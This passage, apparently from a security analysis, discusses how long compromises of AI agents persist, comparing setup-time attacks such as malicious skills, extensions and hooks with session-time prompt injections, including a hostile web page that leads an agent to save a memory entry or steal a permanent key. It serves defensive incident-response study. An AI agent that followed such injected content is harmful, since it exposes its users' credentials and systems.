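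None of these figures measures the time from the first malicious change on a victim's computer to its removal. The altered extension was available for less than half a day, but a backdoor it installed could have remained for months. Conversely, a user may have deleted one of the malicious skills an hour after installing it.

The mechanisms partly support the assumption that a compromise made at setup lasts longer than one made during a session. A prompt injection that saves nothing stops affecting the agent when the session ends, whereas a hook keeps running until someone removes it. But this comparison is partly circular, because an event counts as setup only if it changes what later sessions use. A fairer test would compare attacks by when the attacker first got in. By that measure, a compromise that begins when a hostile web page leads an agent to save a memory entry may last as long as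 one that begins with a malicious skill, and an injection that steals a permanent key can do harm for years.

How long a compromise lasts is also a poor measure of the damage it does. Malware can copy every credential on a laptop in its first minute and may gain little more over the next three months. Persistence matters most when the computer keeps gaining new things to steal, as a developer's laptop does whenever its owner signs in to another service.

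Incident responders could supply the missing evidence by recording, for each case, when the first malicious change appeared, when the last one was removed, and whether the attacker got in through an installation or during a task. They would also have to include compromises that went unnoticed for a long time, which are the hardest to find and would probably raise the average duration most.
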